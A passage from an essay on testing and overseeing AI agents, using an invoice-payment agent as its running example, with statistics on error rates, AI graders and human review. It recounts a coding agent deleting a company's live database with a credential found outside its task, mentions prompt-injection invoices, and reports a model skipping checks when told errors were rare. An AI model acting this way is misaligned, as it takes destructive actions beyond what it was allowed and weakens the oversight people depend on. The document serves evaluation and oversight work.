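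Somebody then has to label the right answer for every invoice. The old payment records are a starting point, but they contain mistakes that nobody noticed at the time. Two clerks can label each invoice independently, with a third person to settle disagreements. This is tedious, but experience with τ-bench suggests that it is worth the trouble. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) used only 26 of the benchmark's original 50 airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys. The agents' accuracy rose significantly on the corrected set.

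The thresholds should depend on severity, and the company should fix them before anybody sees a result. They might look like this:

| Failure | Example | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | Wrong order, missed discount | The 95% interval for the error rate lies wholly below 5% |
| Serious error | Payment to the wrong party | None in the random sample, and none among 200 forged or altered invoices |
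| Forbidden action | Edit to bank details, payment above the limit | The software refuses every attempt |

A clean result in the second row would still be weak evidence about failures as rare as one in three years. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall reliability score for a similar reason, since an average can hide a rare disaster. If the company loosens a threshold after a failure, Rasa's guide treats that as a new product decision, which belongs in the record.

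### What 12 errors in 400 can prove

Suppose the agent makes 12 ordinary errors in the 400 invoices. That is 3%, comfortably under the limit of 5%. But another 400 invoices might have produced 8 errors or 17, so the company needs a range of plausible rates. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in its statistics handbook, recommends the Wilson method. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of invoices and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends of the interval are:

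(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 12 errors in 400 invoices, this method gives an interval of about 1.7% to 5.2%. Across many samples, such intervals contain the true rate about 95% of the time. At 10,000 invoices a month, that is about 170 to 520 errors. The best single estimate is still 3%, but the upper end of the interval is above the company's 5% limit, so the company has not yet shown that the agent meets it.

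The choice of interval can change whether the system passes. NIST also gives a one-sided version, which suits a company that only cares whether the rate is too high. It uses z = 1.645 and puts the upper limit for the same 12 errors at about 4.7%, so the system passes. Both methods are reasonable, but a company that chooses between them after the test could pick the one that gives the result it wants.

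Under the table's criterion, the agent passes with at most 11 errors in 400 invoices and fails with 12, so a dispute over one label could decide the release. A good agent with a true error rate of 3% also has only about a 46% chance of passing. With 1,000 invoices, the same criterion allows 36 errors, and that agent's chance rises to about 88%. A larger test takes more of the clerks' time, but the company should do this calculation before it chooses the sample size, or it may reject an agent that was good enough.

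This assumes that the company drew the invoices independently. If it took all 400 from twenty suppliers, one supplier's odd layout could cause many errors, and the true uncertainty would be larger than the formula gives. Tests with a more complicated structure need other methods, such as the one NIST demonstrated in its report AI 800-3 with data from 22 language models.

### Consistency over repeated runs

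AI agents can give different results on the same case, and a test that runs each case only once cannot detect this. If an agent succeeds on 90% of runs and the runs are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

*Humanity's First Exam*, by Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants, and every model answered each question six times. On single tries, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The researchers also calculated how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly on four tries each, which requires sixteen correct answers. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

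If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, the chance of getting sixteen in a row right would be only about 61%. The models did much better because their failures were concentrated on particular questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and the other half came from questions it sometimes got right. Multiplying probabilities therefore gives only a rough estimate of a real agent's reliability.

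The invoice company might run 100 of its 400 invoices five times each to find out whether the agent's errors are steady or erratic. If the agent always misreads one supplier's layout, a single run exposes the problem and clerks can take over that supplier's invoices. With erratic errors, there is no particular group of invoices to give to clerks. Erratic errors do not increase the monthly total of errors, though, if the agent processes each invoice only once.

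Passing one version of a case was also weak evidence that a model would pass close variants of it. Among the twelve best models, 61% to 85% of the four-variant groups with any failure had exactly one failing variant, while the other three were correct every time. The company's tests should therefore include versions of the same invoice with a different layout, date format or line order.

Kelly and colleagues chose the questions because at least one earlier model had failed them, and the models worked without tools, so the 86% figure doesn't predict performance on invoices. The types of error are more informative. Visual perception errors caused 73% of the wrong answers, and in about 40% of the failures the answer was off by one or wrong in a single element. One wrong digit in an account number is a serious error, which is a good reason to report results on scanned invoices separately.

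Rabanser and colleagues found less encouraging results on multi-step tasks. They ran every task five times on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and found that consistency remained low and had improved little. That may already be out of date for simple questions, since in the Google results Claude Fable 5.1 met the sixteen-answer standard on 50% of the groups and its successor, Fable 5.2, on 74%. Nobody seems to have repeated the multi-step tests on the newest models.

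### The configuration that will go live

These results apply only to the configuration tested, so testers should use the same model version, instructions, tools, permissions and settings that the agent will have in use. Even one setting can make a large difference. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Claude Sonnet 5.5, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers, its score on the sixteen-answer standard rose from 35% to 68%. If a company tests at high effort and then chooses low effort to save money, its test results don't apply to the agent it is using.

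A provider can switch the model that answers requests, even when a business keeps requesting the same one by name. Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash before the final evaluation and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so the researchers left the older model out of their results. A business that had tested the older model might not notice such a switch. It should record the exact version it tests and check that the live system still reports that version. If the version changes, the business has to decide how much to test again.

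### AI models as graders

Clerks cannot read thousands of runs, so many testers use another AI model to grade the results. Ordinary software can grade much of the invoice test by comparing the order number, amount and bank account with the labels, and it does this the same way every time. An AI grader is more useful for judging whether the cited documents support a match or whether a message to a supplier was accurate.

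An automated grader also needs to be tested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, recommends comparing automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample and checking the grader for bias (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). It also warns that automation leads testers to measure what a machine can score easily, which may not be what they wanted to know.

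Overall agreement with people is a poor measure of a grader when errors are rare. A grader that passed every invoice would agree with the clerks 97% of the time and find none of the 12 errors. A grader that catches four errors in five would report only 9 or 10 of them on average, so the agent would pass a limit of 11 errors when it should have failed. The confidence interval would not reveal the grader's mistakes because it accounts only for chance in the sample. A representative sample of 200 invoices would contain about six errors, too few to show how many the grader misses. The company should therefore add about 100 results it knows are wrong to the sample, and report missed errors and false alarms separately.

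Checks on automated graders often miss the bad answers a grader passes, which are more dangerous for a release decision than the good answers it fails. *Humanity's First Exam* has this gap. Its grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a reference answer or marking guide for every question and explicit rules about equivalent answers. A second model from another provider checked the answers marked wrong and found that only 3% might have been acceptable, so the grader was rarely too harsh. The check did not cover the answers it passed, so it could not show how often the grader was too lenient.

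Agreement between two AI graders is only partly reassuring, because they may share blind spots. When two models classified the causes of the failures, they agreed in 84% of cases. They differed more on vaguer questions. One counted 40% of the failures as near misses, while the other counted 32%. The model that counted 40% was also among the 18 models under test, and Kelly and colleagues give this as a reason to treat its figures as approximate.

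Human labels can also be wrong. On the 315 candidate questions for the exam, individuals were right only 80% of the time, and a reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 mistakes to the person rather than the question. When a grader and a clerk disagree about an invoice, somebody should check the invoice before assuming the clerk is right.

### Forbidden actions and hostile inputs

To show that the controls work, testers need to attempt actions that the controls should block. They can do much of this without the AI model, by using the agent's own credentials to try to edit a supplier's bank details or pay an invoice above the payment limit. If the payment system rejects the payment, the company knows that the limit holds whatever the agent does. Otherwise, the company has been relying on the agent to stay within the limit.

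The testers also need inputs from people who are trying to make the agent fail. These could include an invoice with a forged letterhead, an invoice containing instructions to skip the bank check (an attack known as prompt injection), or a fake message from the finance director. After each attempt, the testers should inspect the supplier file and the payment system themselves, because the agent's report that it refused is weak evidence.

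An interval like the one for ordinary errors makes little sense for forged invoices, because forgers do not send a random sample of attacks, and if one approach fails they try another. An agent that resists all 200 forged invoices in a test has not been shown to resist other forgeries. This makes a limit enforced by software much more valuable than a high refusal rate, at least for actions the company can block outright.

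Tests of AI agents for security, performance, resilience, privacy or compliance with policy seem to be rare. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) cites a study of open-source agent projects in which they made up only 7% to 8% of tests. The paper also points out that there is no accepted standard for when a set of agent tests is complete. Private companies may do better, but they publish little about their testing.

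### The PocketOS deletion

In one of the clearest failures of permissions, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the incident to 24 April 2026. PocketOS was using the agent, Cursor, with the model Claude Opus 4.6. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate area for trying out changes, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. That volume held the live database, and the deletion took about nine seconds.

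In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, explains how an agent working in staging could reach live data. The agent found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete storage. When the agent deleted the volume that held the live data, it also deleted the usual backups, which were stored there. The newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old, so on Saturday morning rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings.

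Crane wrote this before Railway recovered the data. According to Crane and Railway's chief executive, Railway recovered everything from backups it kept elsewhere, within 30 minutes of the two getting in touch.

Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's side and confirms most of the technical details. The token gave access to the whole account. A deletion through Railway's programming interface took effect immediately, although the same action on its website could be undone for 48 hours. The two accounts differ on one point, which is whether Railway offered tokens with narrower powers. Crane says it did not, while Abdelwahab says it did but that the setup process made it easy to choose the broadest. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

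Two inexpensive tests would have found the problems. In a permission test, somebody tries to delete a disposable volume in the live account with each credential that the agent could find on its machine. This would have shown that the domain token could delete storage. In a recovery test, somebody deletes a disposable volume that has backups and then tries to restore it. This would have shown that deleting a volume also deleted its backups. Neither test involves the AI model, and no test of the agent's coding ability would have found either problem.

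The agent's written instructions prohibited destructive commands that nobody had requested, but PocketOS needed a control to enforce that rule. Crane also published a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. Because a model writes this kind of text afterwards, on request, it is poor evidence of why the agent acted as it did.

According to Crane, the first reply from Railway's chief executive included "We have evals for this." Whatever those tests covered, the agent got through using an older part of the interface that lacked the delay. Burugupalli and colleagues recommend judging an agent's risk by everything its tools, credentials and connections could plausibly reach if a control failed, not only by what its normal workflow allows. For the invoice agent, that would include an administrator's password in an old script on the same server, even if the agent's official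 access to the payment system is read-only.

### Failed tools and absent reviewers

The testers gather operational evidence by deliberately causing faults. They might make the bank-check service time out, return an old supplier record, or reject the agent's login halfway through an invoice. The agent should then leave the invoice unpaid and pass it to a clerk. Rabanser and colleagues injected similar faults into their tasks with a probability of 20%, and most models completed nearly as many tasks as before. Rewording the instructions affected the models more. The result for faults is encouraging, but completing the task is not always the right response, and an agent that finds a way to pay an invoice while the bank check is down has failed.

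Testers should also check what happens when no one is there to respond. To test the "propose" grant, they can leave the approval queue unattended for two days. The payments should wait, and someone should be warned before the due dates pass. A workflow that treats silence as approval after 24 hours would pass every test with a clerk present. Rasa's guide adds that a log entry reading "handoff sent" does not prove that anyone received the case, so testers should check that the case appears in the clerk's queue.

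Recovery is harder for an agent that pays suppliers than for one that only writes text, because restoring the agent to an earlier state does not bring back money it has already sent. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Restoring the agents to their state just before the first error would have been enough in only 35 of them. In most of the others, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. The proportion may differ in business, because an AI model annotated the runs and most of them came from collections of research tasks. Wang and colleagues also warn that a restored agent can repeat a payment. The invoice company can test for this by stopping the agent just after it pays, restarting it and counting the payments.

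The failed runs also showed a fault that the company could easily miss. In 26 of 58 runs by one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent, and the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. At the invoice company, the equivalent would be a payment proposal that the software fills in after the model stops responding. The testers can check for this by cutting the connection to the model halfway through an invoice and seeing whether a proposal still reaches the clerk.

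## How much human review does a system need?

If an agent makes too many errors on its own, a company can lower the error rate by having clerks check some of the invoices. How many they have to check depends heavily on how the company selects those invoices.

Suppose the company sets a reliability target of 99%, so the agent and its reviewers together may leave up to 100 ordinary errors a month. The agent gives each match a confidence score, and clerks check the 3,000 invoices (30%) with the lowest scores. If those invoices hold 70% of the errors and the clerks fix all 210 of them, 90 errors remain. The error rate falls from 3% to 0.9%, which meets the target.

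If the company picked the 3,000 invoices at random, the clerks would find only about 90 errors and 210 would remain. They would have to check two-thirds of all invoices to meet the target. A payment limit doesn't do much better, since under the "pay within limits" grant clerks approve 4,000 invoices and 180 errors still get through. The limit is worth having anyway because it caps the loss from a misdirected payment.

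### The READY method

The 30% and 70% figures are invented, and a company needs a method for finding its own. Chatrath and colleagues published one in September 2026, called READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment). It begins with the written success rule described earlier, which scores each run as 1 or 0. The paper calls this rule a success predicate.

An oversight policy, written π, determines which cases a person reviews. Its reliability R(π) is the expected share of cases that end in success, after any review. Its cost C(π) is the expected cost per case of running the agent and paying the reviewers. The testers look for the cheapest policy that reaches a target Y:

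minimise C(π), subject to R(π) ≥ Y

A missed discount and a misdirected payment each count as one failure in R, so a company can add a second condition, such as a cap on the probability of a severe loss.

In the simplest kind of policy, the agent finishes a case and states its confidence, and a person reviews the case if the confidence is below a threshold. The reliability is then:

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

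Here c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the share of those accepted cases that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. For the invoices, c is 0.7, a is about 0.987 and h is 1, so R is 0.991. If every review costs the same, the cheapest policy is the one with the fewest reviews.

The confidence scores need to rank wrong answers below right ones, but they do not have to be accurate probabilities. For example, an agent that always reported 99% confidence when it was right and 98% when it was wrong would be far too confident in its wrong answers, but a threshold between the two would flag every error.

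Because the review comes after the agent has finished, testers can run the agent once and try every review threshold on the saved results. This doesn't work if people step in halfway through a case, since that changes what the agent does next. Each policy for stepping in partway needs its own runs or a simulation.

A threshold chosen to suit one set of cases usually performs better on those cases than on new ones. The testers therefore choose the policy using some of the cases, freeze it, and test it on cases they held back. The policy qualifies only if the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for its reliability reaches the target. If it fails, they cannot adjust the threshold and test again on the same cases.

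This is a demanding standard for the invoice company. If the true error rate after review is 0.9%, the company would need a sample of more than 25,000 invoices to show that the rate is below 1%. It would be more practical to review somewhat more invoices and aim for an error rate of, say, 0.5%.

### Similar accuracy, different amounts of review

Chatrath and colleagues tried the method on 16 agent systems, using 750 audits of hospital records like the kidney-injury question described earlier. They used 375 of the audits to choose each system's threshold and the other 375 to test it. Each system had to answer yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and state its confidence as a percentage.

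Two systems with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. On the first half of the cases, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time on its own and Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed them to review 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 audits.

Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its errors than GPT-5.4's. If we pick one right and one wrong verdict at random from the same system, the right one has the higher confidence about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.4. Chance would give 50%. In the half of cases where each system was most confident, Sonnet 5 was right 83.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 79.2%. Across all 16 systems, a system's accuracy barely predicted how well its confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

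A system that ranks its answers well can still need a lot of review. Qwen-3.7-Plus ranked its answers best but needed 61.9% of cases reviewed. MiniMax-M3 was equally accurate and ranked its answers less well, but needed only 33.9%. Each system outputs a limited number of different confidence values, so the threshold can move only in jumps. Qwen's nearest workable threshold overshot the target by 11 points. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five values and could qualify only if people reviewed every case.

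GLM-5.2 scored 76.2% on the held-back cases with only 10.9% of cases reviewed, but it failed the test because the lower end of its interval was 72.5%. The researchers had aimed five points above the target when choosing each threshold. Across a range of targets, 95% of the policies chosen with that margin qualified, compared with 46% without it.

### What the study assumes

No clinician reviewed any of these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, and the comparison depends heavily on that number:

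| Assumed share of reviewed cases that end up right | Review needed, GPT-5.4 | Review needed, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

The gap nearly disappears with perfect reviewers. Using one number for all reviewed cases is also a simplification, because the cases an agent is unsure about are probably harder for people too.

The method helps with this problem by calculating the lowest reviewer accuracy at which a policy would still qualify. For the policies chosen under the 90% assumption, reviewers would have to get at least 67.7% of Sonnet 5's flagged cases right, and at least 80.5% of GPT-5.4's. A company can compare its own reviewers' accuracy with such a figure.

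For the invoice company, the figure is much higher. The agent is already right on 93% of the flagged invoices, so clerks who left only 90% of them right would make the results worse. To meet the 99% target, the clerks can leave at most 10 errors in the 3,000 invoices they check. They therefore have to fix at least 200 of the agent's 210 errors, and real reviewers may not come close to that.

A 76% target is very low because it accepts nearly one wrong audit in four, and three of the systems were right 75.7% of the time with no review. At a target of 85%, every system needed human review of more than 90% of cases, so the agents would have saved reviewers very little work at the levels a hospital might want. A stricter success rule that also counted serious procedural faults as failures raised the average amount of review across all targets from 53.0% to 69.8%. It also narrowed the gap between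 GPT-5.4 (46.9%) and Sonnet 5 (41.6%).

The researchers work for Scale AI, which sells evaluation services and would benefit if businesses decided that ordinary benchmarks were not enough. I would not dismiss the result for that reason, and the formula is easy to check. But the study is better evidence that two equally accurate systems can need different amounts of review than of how much review any real workflow needs.

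### Which cases reach the reviewers

Confidence scores are only one way to choose which cases a person reviews. Chatrath and colleagues also tested a policy that sent every "indeterminate" verdict to a person and used confidence for the rest. It needed slightly less review on average than confidence alone, 48.9% of cases against 53.0%, because the indeterminate verdicts were right only about half the time. They had expected it to waste reviewers' time. An accounts department that knows which suppliers send confusing invoices could similarly send those invoices to a person and use the confidence score for the rest.

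A score cut-off can also stop working when someone changes the rest of the system. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o, an old model, sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics. The eight set-ups tested differed in details such as whether the instructions included examples. Accuracy against human coders' labels varied only from 68.2% to 70.3%. But a rule flagging every answer that scored below 0.99 would have sent 0.9% of answers to reviewers under one set-up and 41.0% under another.

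With the default set-up, the rule flagged 36.0% of the answers, and accuracy among the rest was 83.6%, up from 69.6% overall. The flagged answers therefore contained about 65% of the errors, close to the share in the invoice example. When the model was instructed to reason before answering, the rule flagged only 0.9%, and accuracy among the rest was 68.7%, almost the same as with no review. A manager who saw the review queue shrink from 432 answers to about 11 might wrongly think the system had improved.

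The scores in the reasoning set-up may not have measured confidence in the final answer, because Yorke took them from a single point in the model's output, which could come before the answer. The experiment therefore does not show that reasoning makes models overconfident. The routing was also hypothetical, with no actual reviewers. The results do show that a threshold of 0.99 means little without the exact set-up and the method of extracting the score, so the company should choose its threshold again after changing either.

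Disagreement between set-ups is another possible reason to flag a case. In Yorke's experiment, the eight set-ups disagreed on 24.3% of the questions, and the default set-up was right on 79.0% of the questions where they all agreed. However, a reviewer who saw only the disagreements would have missed 191 questions on which all eight gave the same answer but the human coders had chosen a different topic.

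None of these signals is a good defence against fraud. A forger tries to make an invoice look ordinary, so the agent may well be confident about it. The company should send every change of bank details to a person by a fixed rule, whatever the score.

### When a review is worth its cost

A reliability target treats all errors of one kind alike, but a company also has to decide where its clerks' time does the most good. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a simple rule for this. The paper is theoretical and has no test results. A review has a lower expected cost than accepting the output when:

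q < 1 − r − k/L

Here q is the chance that the output is right, r is the chance that it is still wrong after review, k is the cost of the review, and L is the loss from an error.

Suppose a review takes three minutes and costs 2 euros, an ordinary error costs 40 euros, and clerks fix every error they see. Under the rule, review is then worthwhile when the agent's chance of being right is below 95%. The agent is right on 93% of the flagged invoices, so checking them is worthwhile. It is right on 98.7% of the others, so checking one would cost 2 euros to avoid an expected loss of about 50 cents.

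The threshold is very different for a misdirected payment of 20,000 euros. A review that would catch it is worth 2 euros if the chance of misdirection is above one in 10,000. At three misdirected payments a month, the company should check every invoice. At one in three years, the expected loss is about 6 cents an invoice, so checking them all would waste money. The company does not know which rate is closer to the truth, so it has good reason to check the few invoices with new bank details and have the software block what it can.

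Lonkar also caps the number of reviews, because the company has a limited number of clerks to do them. At three minutes each, 3,000 reviews take 150 hours a month, roughly one full-time job. If no threshold meets both the error limits and the cap, the agent does not qualify to handle any case without human approval. The company would then have to hire more clerks or improve the agent.

### Approving, checking and watching

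The reviewers described so far check finished work before it takes effect, but people can also step in earlier or later. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use agents, describes four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from a Singapore regulator, describes a range from approving every action to observing the agent and auditing it afterwards. Between these extremes, a person might approve every payment, or only payments above a set amount.

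For the invoice company, the main choices compare roughly as follows, at three minutes a review:

| Form of oversight | Reviews a month | Delay | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 10,000 (500 hours) | Every payment waits | Harm is hard to reverse and volume is low |
| Review flagged cases | 3,000 (150 hours) | Flagged payments wait | Volume is high, most errors get flagged, and the rest are cheap to correct |
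| Random checks after payment | 200 (10 hours) | None | Errors are reversible and the company wants to measure them |
| Watch, with power to stop | No fixed number, but somebody must be there | None until somebody stops the agent | Harm builds up slowly enough to interrupt |

In theory, people have the most control when they approve every action. IMDA recommends approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions but considers continuous oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Microsoft has argued for sending people only the actions that are uncertain or have a larger impact. Microsoft sells AI agents, so it has an interest in less review, but the staffing figures support its argument where errors cost little. Approving all 10,000 invoices would take more than three full-time clerks.

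The level of detail an approver sees also affects which errors they catch. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of research on agents, points out that someone who approves a general plan cannot catch a wrong detail in one step, while someone who sees every step may miss the important one among hundreds. For example, a clerk who approves "pay Monday's invoices" cannot notice a wrong digit in an account number. People do seem to engage more with plans, though. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to take a single action. However, plans may simply need changing more often, and Anthropic was arguing for its automated alternative to those requests.

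Standing rules can reduce the number of approvals, but they help only if they allow or forbid some actions without asking the user. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants approved each action, while others first wrote rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action, such as spending money. The rules cut the average number of approval requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of the seven unwanted actions that were blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower in the group with rules.

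Those participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was about to act. They then approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, and the other 15 ran automatically. The groups differed in more than the rules, and trained clerks may do better than volunteers did in a simulation. Still, the result suggests that a company should decide the "never" rules itself, before release, and have the software enforce them.

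Random checks do little to reduce errors directly. If clerks check 200 of the 7,000 unflagged invoices each month, they will find two or three of the 90 errors. The checks are valuable because nobody otherwise looks at those invoices, and the decision not to review them all depends on an estimate that the flagged group contains 70% of the errors. Over six months, 1,200 checks should find about 15 errors if that estimate is right, and about 36 if the confidence score no longer predicts errors.

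Human monitoring works only if there is time to act. Nobody could have stopped the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* similarly argues that an agent that asks permission after an irreversible action is notifying people rather than giving them control. The invoice company can hold the agent's payments until the end of the day, so that a clerk who notices twenty payments to one new account has time to cancel them. Suppliers will rarely notice a delay of a few hours. In a customer-service chat, even a delay of minutes might be unacceptable, so the company would have to rely more on limiting what the agent can do.

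The company can combine these forms of review. Clerks might approve every payment to a changed bank account, check the 3,000 invoices with the lowest confidence, sample 200 of the rest, and use the daily hold to stop anything that looks wrong.

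## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

The invoice company meets its 99% target only if its clerks fix nearly every error that reaches them. Governments have made similar assumptions about the officials who supervise algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) compared such policies with research on how people work with algorithms and concluded that most people cannot provide the intended protection. Green argues that the policies can then do harm, because they give agencies a false sense of security about adopting flawed algorithms and make vendors and policymakers less accountable for the damage. At the invoice company, a clerk who approved a misdirected payment would probably take the blame, even if few clerks would have noticed the altered account number.

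Green wrote before today's AI agents existed. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 studies, and most of the AI in them was also of an older kind. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations, a unit that lets researchers compare different tasks. Combinations outperformed both where people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

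The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 420 papers. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did 0.35 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons had tested the AI alone, results varied widely, and AI agents did most of the paper's searching and data extraction. The average is therefore a poor guide to any one accounts department. It does suggest comparing the agent and its reviewers with the agent alone, which companies may forget to do. People and AI also did better together when they handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may have differed in other ways.

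### When the suggestion is wrong

Researchers can measure automation bias by deliberately giving people wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, so even they got most of the misleading cases wrong. The suggestions didn't come from a real AI, and a 30% error rate is high, so the exact numbers probably don't transfer to a working hospital.

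The share of errors people catch in finished drafts varies widely. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted. By contrast, *For the record*, a review of automated note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This difference may arise partly because garbled dictation is often easier to spot than one false statement in a fluent message.

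Errors are probably also harder to catch when they are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites AI-written clinical summaries that contained invented statements in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%, and argues that errors this rare can escape notice when cases are reviewed one at a time. It also describes a lawsuit in which a lawyer cited non-existent court cases without noticing, and the trial court then relied on them in its order. The invoice clerks face a similar difficulty, because only 7% of the flagged invoices are wrong and a clerk typically approves 13 good ones for each bad one that comes up.

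### A court with and without an assistant

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), a study of debt-collection cases in Los Angeles, gives a more hopeful picture of human review with AI and a worse one of review without it. The court receives up to 30,000 requests a year for judgments against debtors, most of whom never responded. Its attorneys spend about four minutes on each case checking more than a dozen requirements. In an audit of 188 cases that the court had granted, 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment. In one random sample of 92 requests, six had such defects, but the court had rejected none on the grounds audited.

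The researchers then built an assistant on GPT-4.1, an old model. The assistant recommends whether a case meets each requirement and quotes the passages that support its answer. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without it, for up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often, a relative gain of 6.0%, and spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right. They were more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, although those differences could be due to chance.

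The quotations probably explain much of this. A case file runs to about 55 pages, and checking a highlighted sentence is quicker than finding it. Assisted students made 62% fewer errors on the debt's balance at the time the original lender wrote it off, which takes a long search to verify. Checking the debt's chain of ownership takes more reasoning, and students caught half of the defects there with or without the assistant, though there were only six defects.

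Students working without the assistant rejected eight of the 11 cases with defects that should have prevented judgment, and students with it rejected nine. The court had rejected none in its own sample. The students had an explicit checklist and more than twice the court's usual time, which may have raised the catch rate more than the AI did. They also wrongly rejected 18% of the cases with no such defect when working without the assistant, and 9% when working with it.

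### What people do when asked to oversee

Experts asked to oversee an AI without further guidance often go back to doing the task themselves. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops with 12 people who had experience grading student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Most started by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's, but they soon found this slow and frustrating. Some then focused on answers with full marks or none, or on students who might fail because of a marking mistake.

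The workshops did not measure how many wrong marks participants caught, so they are evidence only about habits. Participants still had useful ideas for a better screen. Two groups removed the accept button for individual answers because it tempted people to regrade everything. One participant wanted to begin with the answers the AI was least sure of, "where they need me most". The invoice company chooses its 3,000 invoices in roughly the same way.

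Experienced software developers have the opposite habit. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports interviews with 17 of them in mid-2025, 12 from the company where the researchers work. They rarely watched an agent while it ran, and most of their checking came afterwards. To get through it, they took four kinds of shortcut:

- They read the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
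- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, even though the agent had sometimes written the tests.
- They skimmed summaries and looked for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they did not know.

The last habit is worrying because the reviewer is least able to notice an error in that situation. One developer, who had released a feature in a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Others were much stricter, and one approved every line of code that colleagues would depend on. The interviews do not show how many errors the shortcuts let through. An invoice clerk could easily develop similar shortcuts, such as trusting a green tick beside "bank details checked" without opening the supplier file.

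### Reviewers who hear that the AI is good

Reviewers may decide whether to check at all based on how many errors they expect. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, tested this in October with AI models, not people, as the reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs, each with nine figures, and could look up the true figures one line at a time. In the main comparison, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When told the true rate, the model checked something in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure got through. When told the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

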